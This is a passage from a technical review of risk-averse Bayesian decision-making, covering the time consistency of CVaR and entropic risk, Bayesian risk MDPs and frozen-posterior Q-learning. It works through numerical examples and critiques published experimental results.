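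| Result | Probability | Distorted probability | New tail fraction | Machine | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.05 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.05 |

The agent now uses the machine after either result, and the weighted average of the two values equals the original value: 0.6 × 0.111 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.333. The agent becomes less cautious after bad news and more cautious after good news because it had already allowed for the bad news at the start.

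Updating the pessimistic prior by Bayes' rule gives the same value, 0.111. For $J_{\text{model}}$, an agent can therefore stay consistent by fixing the opponent's prior at the start and maximising the mean from then on. Solving Sharma and colleagues' game gives such a prior, although the agent may have to randomise where it is indifferent between actions.

*Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) similarly concludes that, when a risk measure is applied to a final outcome, describing the optimal decisions requires a risk profile that varies over time. An early version of Pflug and Pichler's *Time Consistency Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals* (2012) uses counterexamples to show that only the mean and the worst case are consistent without such changes of probability.

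The agent has to find the plan first, because the tail fractions depend on it. Optimising the actions inside the minimum would bring back the flaw in the budget recursion.

The pooled criterion has a second problem. The opponent can move some of the sound machine's probability from one inspection result to the other without changing the total of 0.333, so every tail fraction from 0.8 to 1 after a bad result is compatible with the original value. At 0.8, however, the machine is again worth 0 and the agent switches. The agent keeps to the plan only if the tail fraction is above about 0.842. The distortion must therefore be not only a worst case but also one to which the original plan is the best reply.

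### Why exponential utility is consistent only for the pooled return

Entropic risk needs no such adjustment if the agent applies it to the total return. Let $r$ be the reward collected before an observation $h$ and $G'$ the reward still to come. Then

$$E\big[e^{-\beta(r+G')}\big] = E\Big[e^{-\beta r}\,E\big[e^{-\beta G'} \mid h\big]\Big].$$

The reward already collected multiplies the term for every remaining option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The outer expectation is an average over observations, so an action that lowers the inner term after one observation also lowers the whole expression. The best action after an observation is therefore the one the agent would have planned for that observation at the start. With discounting, the agent uses $\beta\gamma^t$ at step $t$, as in RASR.

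The argument fails if the agent applies entropic risk to the expected return of each model, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do. At $\beta = 3$ the inspection problem gives:

| Option | Entropic risk over model means | Entropic risk of the pooled return |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: machine whatever the result | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| At the start: machine only after a good result | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| After a bad result: machine | 0.070 | 0.070 |
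| After a bad result: fallback | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The agent in the first column plans to use the fallback after a bad result, but uses the machine when it gets one. The CVaR agent does the opposite. Before the inspection, the first agent averages over results within each model. If the machine is sound, using the fallback after an occasional false alarm lowers the expected payoff only from 1 to 0.81, and the exponential is nearly the same for two payoffs that high. After a bad result, there are no other results to average over, so the agent compares a payoff of 1 with one of 0.05. The pooled criterion applies the exponential to each run before averaging, so an agent using it plans to use the machine after a bad result and then does so.

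### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Entropic risk is essentially the only measure with this property. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, considered measures that are monotone, translation-invariant and law-invariant, so that the value at the start depends only on the distribution of the total payoff. They also required that any loss with positive probability should count for something. If such a measure is time-consistent, it is entropic:

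$$\rho_t(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{-\beta Z} \mid h_t\big],$$

with the same $\beta$ after every history $h_t$. The family includes the mean ($\beta = 0$), the worst case ($\beta = \infty$) and risk-seeking versions with negative $\beta$. The only coherent members are the mean and the worst case, so the theorem rules out CVaR at every tail fraction between 0 and 1.

The proof starts from a small bet that wins or loses an amount $\varepsilon$ with equal probability. Some fixed payment makes the bet exactly acceptable, and entropic risk gives the same payment for some $\beta$. Law invariance and consistency imply that the payment is the same at every later step. A chain of such bets therefore stays exactly acceptable, whatever rule the agent uses to stop within a fixed time. With a suitable stopping rule, the final total can approximate any bounded distribution. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,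 the measure must agree with entropic risk on every bounded distribution.

The class of consistent criteria is larger without translation invariance. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under some continuity conditions, a consistent, law-invariant criterion is the certainty equivalent of an expected utility, $u^{-1}(E[u(Z)])$, for some increasing function $u$. For most such functions, the agent has to remember the reward collected so far, because it affects the choice between later gambles.

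Their original theorem assumes an infinite horizon. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two periods are enough. Both versions assume that each period brings new randomness of every kind, so a CVaR agent may still follow its original plan in some problems. For instance, if the fallback paid 0.2, the inspection agent would plan to use it after a bad result and would do so.

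The theorem covers only the pooled return. $J_{\text{model}}$ is not a law-invariant function of that return. At $\alpha = 0.75$, it gives 0.5 to a known fair coin and 0.333 to an arm that either always pays 1 or always pays 0, although both payoffs have the same distribution. Which measures work across models is therefore a separate question.

### Fixed models and resampled models

Benyamine and colleagues answer this question for one kind of algorithm, dynamic programming over physical states. They distinguish two assumptions about the unknown transition probabilities. With a fixed model, which they call "static", the probabilities are drawn once at the start and stay the same for the whole run. With resampled models, they are drawn again each period, independently and from the same distribution. Bayes-adaptive learning usually assumes a fixed model, because past observations are informative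 only if the model persists.

Take a stationary policy $\pi$ and let $V^\pi(s) = \rho_\mu(E[G \mid \theta, s])$ be its value from state $s$. The candidate for a Bellman equation is

$$V^\pi(s) = \rho_\mu\Big(R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p_\theta(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\Big).$$

Benyamine and colleagues' first condition is that this equation holds for every stationary policy. Their second is that the optimal value satisfies the same equation with the best action chosen on the right-hand side. Each condition must hold in every problem where the set of possible models is convex and the agent's uncertainty about each state is independent of its uncertainty about the others. These restrictions make the conditions easier to meet. Without them, even planning for the worst case can fail to meet the conditions.

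The mean already fails for a fixed model. For the earlier process that pays 1 per period until it stops, with a discount factor of 0.5, the expected total given a survival probability $x$ is $1/(1 - x/2)$. Its average over the uniform prior is $2\log 2 = 1.386$. Putting this value into the right-hand side of the equation gives

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.386 = 1.347.$$

The two numbers differ because the equation uses the prior mean of 0.5 for survival and then values the remaining periods as if the process were new. After one period of survival, the density of $x$ is $2x$, with a mean of 2/3, and the expected total from there is 1.545. Using this updated value gives the correct total, 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.545 = 1.386. If $x$ is redrawn every period, the equation becomes $V = 1 + V/4$ and correctly gives 1.333.

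### Which measures survive

Benyamine and colleagues show that, under either condition, a law-invariant risk measure must satisfy two rules unless it gives everything the same value. Scaling a quantity must scale its value by the same factor, and the value of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their values. Both rules follow from a small problem in which an uncertain transition leads to one or two later states. Entropic risk breaks the first rule, and CVaR breaks the second. For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, a quantity distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has a value of 0.25, but the sum of two independent ones has a value of 0.667 rather than 0.5.

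If the measure is also monotone, a theorem of Mu and colleagues implies that it is a weighted average of entropic measures with different values of $\beta$. The scaling property leaves only the best case, the mean and the worst case in that average. An argument about products of independent quantities rules out mixtures of these three, and the example above then rules out the mean for fixed models. The next table gives the complete list.

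| Assumption besides law invariance | Fixed model | Resampled models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Worst case, best case | Worst case, best case, mean |
| Continuous in the quantiles | None | Mean |

In the monotone case, a measure that meets either condition also meets the other. This is surprising because the first condition concerns every stationary policy, while the second concerns only the optimal value.

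Entropic risk passes Kupper and Schachermayer's test but fails Benyamine and colleagues' test because the two apply the risk measure to different quantities and allow decisions to depend on different information. Kupper and Schachermayer apply it to the total payoff and let the agent condition on everything it has seen. Benyamine and colleagues apply it to each model's expected return and let the value function depend only on the physical state. Calculating an expected return involves multiplying later values by transition probabilities and a discount factor, and entropic risk does not scale in proportion to either.

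Worst-case and best-case risk measures are unattractive for a learning agent because evidence does not affect them until it rules a model out completely.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out one solution method but doesn't invalidate the objectives. Benyamine and colleagues point out that an agent could still optimise a static criterion directly, for example with gradient steps, or use a larger state.

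The state must include different information for different criteria. The belief is enough for the mean, as the survival example shows, and for entropic risk of the pooled return, if the agent also tracks time when it discounts. It is not enough for CVaR, since the inspection agent tracked its belief exactly and still changed its plan. The agent also needs a record of its original risk assessment. For pooled CVaR, this record can be the reward so far together with a fixed threshold; for $J_{\text{model}}$, it can be the pessimistic prior.

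The other way to keep plans from changing is to give up law invariance and use a nested criterion. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) calls a measure decomposable if it is a composition of one-step coherent measures. An agent that plans backwards through such a composition finds actions that are still optimal when it reaches them, because it plans each later choice with the same one-step measure that it will use when it makes that choice.

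Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker requirement, adapted law invariance, which allows the value to depend on both the distribution of the payoff and how information about it arrives. Under mild regularity conditions, the time-consistent measures that meet this requirement, which include nested CVaR, are exactly those that apply a law-invariant one-step measure to the next period's value, working backwards from the final period.

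When an agent applies a risk measure at each stage of learning, two payoffs with the same distribution can have different values. Suppose an agent receives 1 unless two fair coins both land tails, and uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$. If it sees both coins at once, the payoff is worth (0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = 0.667. If it sees them one at a time, the payoff is worth 1 after a first head and 0.333 after a first tail. Applying CVaR again to these two values gives (0.5 × 0.333 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.75 = 0.556. The agent makes no decision between the coins, so the lower value comes entirely from learning the result in two stages.

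## Bayesian risk MDPs: applying the risk measure at every step

An agent keeps to its plan if it evaluates each future choice by the same rule it will use when it makes that choice. The Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP) of Lin and colleagues builds this consistency into its objective. At each step, the agent calculates the expected value under each model, applies a risk measure across models using the posterior at that step, and uses the result to evaluate the previous step.

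### An earlier measure that adds risks instead of compounding them

Bäuerle and Mundt (2008), in *A Bayesian approach to incorporate model ambiguity in a dynamic risk measure*, had already combined Bayesian updating with a risk measure applied period by period. They measure the risk of an income stream whose distribution depends on an unknown parameter. For each period, they take a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of that period's income, given everything observed before it. The value of the stream is the expected discounted sum of these averages. Each period's income distribution is averaged over the posterior, so the measure combines uncertainty about the parameter with the randomness of income. The measure adds the risks of separate periods and does not nest one CVaR inside another.

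Bäuerle and Mundt were surprised to find that a coin-tossing game can be worth more when the probability of heads is unknown. The game pays 1 if at least two of three tosses are heads. It is worth 0.442 if the coin is known to be fair, and 0.445 if the probability of heads is unknown and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The player wins half the time in both cases. But with an unknown coin, early tosses are evidence about later ones, so the first two are both heads with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. The player is therefore more often sure of winning before the last toss, and the measure penalises only the uncertainty that remains when the last period begins. Bäuerle and Mundt prove that not knowing the parameter also lowers the measured risk in a standard binomial model of share prices, but they find no general rule.

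### The nested objective

Lin and colleagues have an agent that makes decisions, and their risks compound. They write the environment as $s_{t+1} = g_t(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$, where the function $g_t$ is known and the distribution of the random input $\xi_t$ depends on the unknown $\theta$. For rewards, their objective over $T$ steps is

$$\max_\pi\; \rho_{\mu_0} E_{\theta_0}\Big[R_0 + \rho_{\mu_1} E_{\theta_1}\big[R_1 + \cdots + \rho_{\mu_{T-1}} E_{\theta_{T-1}}[R_{T-1}]\big]\Big].$$

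Here $\mu_t$ is the posterior after $t$ observations, $E_{\theta_t}$ averages over $\xi_t$ under the model $\theta_t$, and $\rho_{\mu_t}$ applies the risk measure across models drawn from $\mu_t$. The dynamic programming equation follows directly:

$$V_t(s,\mu) = \max_a\; \rho_\mu\Big(E_\theta\big[R_t(s,a,\xi) + V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\big]\Big).$$

This is the recursion of Ma and colleagues with a plain mean inside each model. Because the updated posterior $\mu'$ appears on the right-hand side, the plan accounts for future learning, unlike one made with a frozen posterior.

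The criterion is time-consistent because an agent that reaches state $s'$ with posterior $\mu'$ and replans solves the same problem that defines $V_{t+1}(s',\mu')$. Since the risk measure is monotone, the best continuation on arrival is also the best when evaluated from the start.

*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) uses the same construction for known models. It cites a theorem that, under weak assumptions, composing one-step measures is also necessary for time consistency. *Risk Filtering and Risk-Averse Control of Markovian Systems Subject to Model Uncertainty* (2022) gives a general theory for unknown parameters. Each step applies one risk measure to the next outcome under each parameter value and another across parameter values.

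However, time consistency alone is a weak reason to choose particular one-step risk measures, so the choice still needs its own justification. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a policy and, under one assumption, constructs one-step risk measures that make this policy time-consistent.

The tail fraction is also hard to interpret, because a value that is mild for one decision can be severe over a sequence. The opponent in the reweighting form of CVaR can reweight the models again at every step. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it can multiply a model's probability by up to 1.67 each time, and over six steps these factors can compound to about 21.

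### The nested value of the inspection plan

The inspection example illustrates the nested criterion. The agent sees an inspection result, then chooses between the machine and the fallback, with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$ taken over the two models.

After a good result, the machine is worth 0.733, as before. After a bad one it is worth 0, so the agent takes the fallback, which is worth 0.05. One step earlier, the agent averages these two values under each model. A sound machine passes with probability 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.733 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.597. A faulty one passes with probability 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.733 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.187. CVaR puts a weight of 1/3 on the sound model and 2/3 on the faulty one, so the nested value is 0.597/3 + 2 × 0.187/3 = 0.323.

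The plan to use the machine regardless of the result has a nested value of only 0.293, because continuing with it after a bad result is worth 0 instead of 0.05. The nested agent therefore plans to use the machine only after a good result, and it follows that plan.

The static value of this plan was 0.297, lower than 0.323. This seems odd at first, because the nested agent applies CVaR twice and the static agent only once. It also seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' result that, for rewards, the nested value of a plan is never higher than its static value.

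This happens because the nested objective uses a separate model at every step. The agent draws $\theta_0$ from the prior, observes $\xi_0$, and then draws a new $\theta_1$ from the updated posterior. Suppose $\theta_0$ is "sound" and the inspection result is good. The posterior probability of a sound machine is then 0.8, so $\theta_1$ is "faulty" with probability 0.2. If the model were fixed, a machine that was sound during the inspection would still be sound afterwards.

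The static side of the inequality also redraws the model, because it removes the inner CVaR but evaluates the last reward using the posterior after $\xi_0$ instead of $\theta_0$. After a good result, the machine's expected reward is 0.8. The plan's expected reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65 if the first draw is sound and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 if it is faulty. The CVaR is 0.65/3 + 2 × 0.20/3 = 0.350. The next table compares the three evaluations of the same plan.

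| Evaluation | First draw sound | First draw faulty | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed model | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.425 | 0.297 |
| Static, redrawn model | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.350 |
| Nested | 0.597 | 0.187 | 0.392 | 0.323 |

Redrawing does not change the mean, so the ordinary Bayes-adaptive recursion can use posterior probabilities at every step without error. But redrawing brings the two models' values closer together, which reduces the CVaR penalty. The inequality holds here, since 0.323 is below 0.350, but it does not cover the comparison between the nested value and the 0.297 of a machine that stays sound or stays faulty. Against a fixed model, the order can go either way. For the plan that always uses the machine, the nested value of 0.293 is below the static value of 0.333.

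Lin and colleagues also misread their inequality. They conclude that the static criterion always leads to a higher expected cost, but in terms of costs, the nested value is the higher side of the inequality. Both sides are also risk-adjusted evaluations of a plan, not predictions of what it will cost.

The difference between the nested value and the static value with a fixed model can change a decision. The nested agent would refuse the rival's offer of 0.31 because it values its plan at 0.323. The sophisticated agent foresees the same behaviour but values it at 0.297, so it would accept.

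### The link to partially observed problems

Exact dynamic programming has to cover every possible posterior. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues turn to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the agent cannot see the whole state and plans using a belief about it. We can treat an MDP with an unknown model as a POMDP by making $\theta$ a hidden part of the state that never changes.

A fixed plan has an expected return under each model. Without risk aversion, the plan's value is the average of these returns weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable value is therefore the upper envelope of a set of linear functions, one per plan. POMDP researchers call the function that maps each model to a plan's expected return an α-function, where α is unrelated to the tail fraction.

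With CVaR, Lin and colleagues obtain a similar formula, but each function contains the updated posterior inside the positive part $(x)^+$, so the value is no longer piecewise linear. The number of functions also grows too quickly to be practical. If one step has $n$ functions, the step before has $|A|\,n^{|\Xi|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|\Xi|$ the number of outcomes. With five stakes and two outcomes, the count goes from 5 to 125, then 78,125, then about 30 billion.

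Their approximation keeps one function per action. It fixes a threshold $u_t$ for every step and computes, from the last step backwards,

$$g_t(s,a,\theta) = u_t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(u_t - E_\theta[R_t(s,a,\xi)] - \max_{a'} E_\theta[g_{t+1}(s',a',\theta)]\Big)^+.$$

The estimated initial value is the average of $g_0(s,a,\theta)$ over the prior, maximized over actions. Gradient steps then adjust the thresholds to raise this value, and the calculation repeats. When the agent acts, it picks the action with the highest average of $g_t$ under its current posterior, so it still responds to evidence.

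Lin and colleagues prove that the approximate value is convex in the thresholds when costs and transitions are convex, which would let gradient steps find the best thresholds. Their proof also requires a continuous range of actions, but the gambler in their test chooses from five stakes, so the search could stop at a local optimum there.

### An upper bound that can fail

Lin and colleagues also state that the approximate cost is an upper bound on the true optimal cost. The formula above does not guarantee this, because it takes the maximum over $a'$ separately for each $\theta$, as if the agent knew which model was true when choosing its next action. This makes the approximate value too optimistic. Using one threshold for all histories at a given step makes it too pessimistic, and which error is larger depends on the problem.

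Both cases occur in the inspection example. The approximation assumes that the agent will use a sound machine and replace a faulty one. At $\alpha = 0.75$ it gives 0.156, well below the exact value of 0.323, so the bound holds but is loose. At $\alpha = 0.95$ it gives at least 0.474, while the exact value is 0.464. The approximate cost is then lower than any real policy can achieve.

In the betting test below, the approximate cost exceeded the exact one by between zero and 33 per cent across the eleven priors tried. Lin and colleagues call the difference small, which fits only part of that range. The approximate policies still performed close to the exact ones, and the method took less than a tenth of the computing time.

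### The betting test

A gambler starts with 60 units and plays six rounds, staking 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 units in each. A win pays twice the stake, so betting is profitable on average if the probability of winning exceeds 1/3. The gambler considers six possible win rates (0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9), gives them equal prior probability, and updates on $N$ past results before play begins. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on 100 independent data sets. The table shows the mean cost, where a negative cost is a profit, with the variance across data sets in brackets.

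| Method | Win rate 0.45, N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 | Win rate 0.55, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-MDP, α = 0.6, exact | −7.83 (14.67) | −8.82 (9.92) | −9.26 (7.51) | −17.83 (8.24) |
| BR-MDP, α = 0.6, approximate | −7.21 (15.44) | −8.26 (11.42) | −9.13 (7.73) | −17.16 (6.50) |
| Fitted model | −5.88 (54.12) | −6.30 (26.46) | −9.45 (9.92) | −17.95 (34.22) |
| BR-MDP, worst case | −2.12 (6.66) | −2.38 (7.02) | −1.15 (3.42) | −4.25 (4.49) |
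| Distributionally robust | −0.10 (1.09) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

With ten past results and a true win rate of 0.45, the BR-MDP gambler has a mean cost of −8.82 and a variance of 9.92. The gambler who treats the fitted win rate as the true one has a mean cost of −6.30 and a variance of 26.46. The best policy at this win rate, staking 5 in every round, would have a mean cost of −10.5. The distributionally robust gambler plans for the worst of a sample of models drawn from the posterior and never bets.

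The gambler using the fitted model never bet in the 40 of 100 data sets where the observed win rate was below 1/3, and it staked 5 every time in the other 60. This accounts for its mean profit of 0.6 × 10.5 = 6.30 and variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 10.5² = 26.46. In those 40 data sets, the BR-MDP gambler also began by not betting, but it updated its posterior as it watched the results and started to bet.

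Forty such data sets is a lot, since the probability of three or fewer wins in ten is 0.27. The figures for 100 past results and a true win rate of 0.55 are harder to explain. The chance that the data lead the fitted model not to bet is about one in 100,000, so the model should earn 19.5 with essentially no variance. The reported profit is 18.25 with a variance of 6.92. The general pattern is believable, but I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of the gaps.

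The test also leaves out the most informative comparison, a risk-neutral gambler who updates a posterior. Lin and colleagues credit the improvement to time consistency, which they equate with adapting to data. These are different properties, and a risk-neutral Bayesian gambler also adapts to data. In the spread-betting test of Ma and colleagues, learning during play accounted for most of the fall in variance.

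### A worst-case gambler who bets

The fourth row of the table should not be possible as described. In the worst-case setting, the gambler evaluates each stake under the least favourable model that the posterior does not rule out. Wins and losses are both possible under every model, so no amount of data rules out a win rate of 0.1, at which each unit staked loses 0.7 on average. The gambler should therefore decline the last bet and, by backward induction, every earlier one. Its cost should be 0, like that of the distributionally robust gambler.

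Rounding may partly explain this result. The "exact" method stores posterior probabilities in steps of 0.1. After seven wins in ten, the win rate of 0.3 has a posterior probability of 1.6 per cent, and 0.1 has far less. If the program rounds to the nearest step, both probabilities become zero. The worst remaining model then has a win rate of 0.45, at which every bet is profitable, so the gambler bets.

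Rounding cannot explain the column with 100 past results, though. It would delete both losing models before play began in about three-quarters of those data sets, so the worst-case gambler's mean profit should be around 8 or more. The reported profit is 1.15, lower than with ten past results. Lin and colleagues present the contrast between this gambler and the distributionally robust one as especially clear evidence for the nested form. But if the posterior keeps all its models, the nested worst case is at least as cautious as the static one, so the contrast must come from something else in the implementation.

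### The inventory test

In the second test, a warehouse manager starts with 5 units, can store 15, and orders stock over six periods. Each unit left over costs 4 and each unit of unmet demand costs 6. Demand follows a Poisson distribution cut off at 20. Its mean is 12, but the manager knows only that the mean is one of seven values from 4 to 16. Lin and colleagues report the following results when the manager has ten past observations.

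| Method | Mean cost | Variance | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-MDP, α = 0.6, exact | 81.63 | 5.15 | 2,951 |
| BR-MDP, α = 0.6, approximate | 83.55 | 12.82 | 225 |
| Fitted model | 84.44 | 54.17 | 2.6 |
| BR-MDP, worst case | 83.25 | 3.46 | 2,947 |
| Distributionally robust | 99.77 | 0.00 | 2.4 |

A manager who knew the mean would incur a cost of roughly 80, so all methods except the distributionally robust one come close to the best possible average. The methods differ mainly in variance, which is about 90 per cent lower with the exact BR-MDP than with the fitted model. The approximation keeps much of this reduction but loses two-thirds of the small improvement in mean cost. As in the betting test, the worst-case manager does much better than the distributionally robust one, and updating a posterior that keeps all seven models does not explain this difference.

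### An infinite horizon

The approximation needs a separate threshold for each step, so it does not suit problems that run indefinitely. Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, add a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ and use one value function for all steps:

$$V(s,\mu) = \max_a\; \rho_\mu\Big(E_\theta\big[R(s,a,\xi) + \gamma V(s',\mu')\big]\Big).$$

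As with the recursion of Ma and colleagues, discounting ensures that the equation has exactly one bounded solution. This solution is also the smallest function that is at least as large as the right-hand side for every action, state and posterior. The problem can therefore be written as an optimisation with one constraint for each combination of the three. The constraints are differences of convex functions, for which standard solvers exist. Each constraint also contains a small optimisation, because CVaR needs a different threshold at every posterior.

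There are infinitely many posteriors, so Lin and Zhou work with a finite list and extend it gradually:

1. Start with the prior and the beliefs that put all their probability on a single model.
2. Solve the optimisation for the posteriors on the list. When an observation leads to a posterior that is not on the list, represent it as a weighted average of ones that are, and average their values in the same way.
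3. Turn the solution into a policy with a finite memory, in which each memory state stands for one pair of physical state and listed posterior, and compute the value of this policy.
4. Stop if the values from the second and third steps are close. Otherwise add the reachable posteriors that lie furthest from the list, and repeat.

The stopping rule assumes that the optimal value lies between the two computed values. For rewards, this requires that averaging the values of listed posteriors gives an overestimate, as it does in a risk-neutral POMDP, where the value is convex in the belief. The proof in an earlier version of *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2023) holds the updated posterior fixed while varying the prior, even though the updated posterior depends on the prior.

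Convexity fails in the inspection example. When the prior probability that the machine is sound is 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the nested values are 0.084, 0.107 and 0.126 respectively. The average of the first and last values is 0.105, but convexity would require it to be at least 0.107. A small gap between the two computed values therefore does not guarantee a near-optimal policy when the agent uses CVaR.

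Lin and Zhou tested the method on a path-planning problem with 200 independent data sets, and this time included a risk-neutral Bayesian planner. The table gives the mean cost with its standard error, and the mean cost over the worst 5 per cent of data sets.

| Method | 10 data points: mean | Worst 5% | 1,000 data points: mean | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, risk-neutral | 70.06 (0.51) | 85.72 | 64.15 (0.05) | 66.34 |
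| BR-MDP, α = 0.2 | 66.02 (0.38) | 79.97 | 65.17 (0.04) | 66.26 |
| BR-MDP, α = 0.05 | 67.51 (0.24) | 75.67 | 65.18 (0.03) | 66.14 |
| Distributionally robust | 79.43 (0.15) | 81.64 | 65.22 (0.03) | 66.43 |
| Fitted model | 82.59 (0.59) | 94.10 | 64.31 (0.12) | 67.55 |

With ten data points, planning with the posterior gives a mean cost 12.5 lower than planning with the fitted model, even without risk aversion. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ lowers the mean by another 4. Compared with $\alpha = 0.2$, the smaller tail fraction raises the mean by 1.5 but lowers the cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases by more than 4. However, these cases are unlucky data sets under one true model rather than bad models under the posterior, so the column does not measure the quantity that the planners optimise.

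As with the Frozen Lake results of Wang and colleagues, risk aversion may have reduced the mean cost only because caution happens to work well in the single true model used for every data set. With 1,000 data points, risk aversion raises the mean cost by about 1 unit, as it usually does, and improves the worst 5 per cent by at most 0.2. The risk-averse planners take about 2,600 seconds per data set, compared with 970 for the risk-neutral planner and about 60 for the fitted model.

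### Learning without exploration

In the BR-MDP, as in the model of Ma and colleagues, the agent sees $\xi_t$ whatever it does, so its action does not affect how it updates the posterior. A gambler who stakes nothing still sees whether the bet would have won, and learns as much as one who stakes 5. This is how the BR-MDP gambler recovered from the 40 discouraging data sets. If it saw results only after placing a bet, its initial refusal would have left the posterior unchanged, so it would have refused in every later round.

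The warehouse manager likewise observes the full demand, including any the manager cannot meet. A real warehouse that runs out of stock often records only its sales, so ordering more would also provide information about demand. Bäuerle and Mundt make the same assumption, and their posterior does not depend on the policy. Lin and Zhou also keep the update rule, and their algorithm infers the input from the observed transition, so every transition must reveal it.

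The tests therefore show how a nested risk measure behaves when evidence arrives regardless of what the agent does. They involve learning but no exploration, because the agent never has to give up reward or accept a risk to gain information. The approximate algorithm of Lin and colleagues could not have weighed that trade-off anyway, because it plans as though the agent will know the true model from the next step on. Under that assumption, the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything for information.

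## Bayesian risk recursions with a frozen posterior

A BR-MDP is expensive to solve exactly because the posterior is part of the state. Methods for online learning avoid this by freezing the posterior. The agent computes a policy as though its current posterior would never change, runs the policy for a while, then updates the posterior and solves the problem again. For a fixed posterior $\mu$, the equation is

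$$V_\mu(s) = \max_a\; \rho_\mu\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\mu(s')\Big).$$

This equation has $\mu$ on both sides, while the full BR-MDP has the updated posterior $\mu'$ on the right-hand side. A grid with 16 cells therefore has 16 states, no matter how many posteriors the agent could reach, and the best policy takes one fixed action in each state.

Wang and Zhou proved in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) that the equation has exactly one solution. Each application of the equation multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, as in the recursion of Ma and colleagues. The risk measure must be monotone and translation-invariant but need not be coherent, so the argument covers VaR as well as CVaR.

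### What the plan leaves out

The recursion implicitly draws a new model independently from the same $\mu$ at every step, which is the resampled-model assumption of Benyamine and colleagues. Nothing that happens at one step is evidence about the model at the next, so no action has informational value within the plan.

The operator with ten days and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, for example, never tries the new machine. Trying it once and then using whichever machine looks better had a higher static value, but the frozen agent cannot represent that plan. A risk-neutral frozen agent would not try the new machine either, because it still looks worse than the old one every day.

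Shapiro, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Bayesian Optimal Control with Unknown Randomness Distributions*, use the same scheme without risk aversion and accept a suboptimal plan because it is easier to compute. They also study problems such as stock control, where the agent's actions don't affect the data it receives. Freezing the posterior does less harm in these problems, but it still does some. For example, a manager who is about to learn more about demand may have reason to order less now and keep options open, which a plan based on a frozen posterior ignores.

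### Whether successive policies agree

While the posterior stays fixed, the policy is time-consistent, because the agent would solve the same equation in every state it reaches. After an update it solves a different equation, which it did not account for in its old plan. In the inspection problem, the frozen agent behaves like Strotz's naive agent. It plans to use the machine whatever the result, but takes the fallback after a bad one. Wang and Zhou give time consistency as an advantage of the nested form, but the frozen version is time-consistent only until the next update.

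The disagreements shrink as data accumulate. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the successive value functions and policies converge to the optimal ones if the assumed family of distributions contains the true one. With one observation per episode, the error in the value decreases at the rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ episodes. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the limits are optimal for the distribution in the family closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

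### Learning from data the agent does not control

In the 2023 paper, the agent trains in a simulator while someone else's policy runs in the real environment and supplies batches of observed transitions. After each batch, the agent updates its Dirichlet posteriors and improves its Q-function, which gives the risk-adjusted value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. One improvement step works as follows:

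1. For each state and action, draw $N$ sets of transition probabilities from the posterior.
2. Compute the reward plus discounted continuation value under each set.
3. For CVaR, average the lowest $\alpha N$ results (rounding up). For VaR, take the highest of those.
4. Move the stored value part of the way towards this estimate.

The estimate is biased because risk measures are not linear. If the results are normally distributed, ten draws at $\alpha = 0.2$ give an average CVaR estimate 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.40 below. Wang and Zhou therefore draw more models for a state-action pair that has received no new data, and fewer, down to a minimum, for one that has. The growing sample removes the bias for pairs without new data, and the narrowing posterior removes it for the rest.

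The Q-function provably converges to a limit that depends on the data. The limit uses the true transition probabilities for state-action pairs that appear infinitely often and the last posterior for the rest, so estimates for the rest remain cautious forever. The agent is certain to learn the true optimum only if the policy that collects the data keeps trying every state-action pair.

The tests use two problems. In one, ten coins each land heads with probability 0.4, and the agent bets 1 on whether the next toss will have more or fewer heads than the last, or abstains. It starts with ten observations and receives one more per stage. In the other, a warehouse holds up to 10 units, and the agent starts with 20 observations and receives five more in each of 60 stages. Both risk-averse versions ended with higher and steadier returns than two distributionally robust methods. Those methods did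 not update their set of models, so learning may explain much of the difference. The risk-averse versions had lower mean returns than a risk-neutral Bayesian agent, but their returns varied less.

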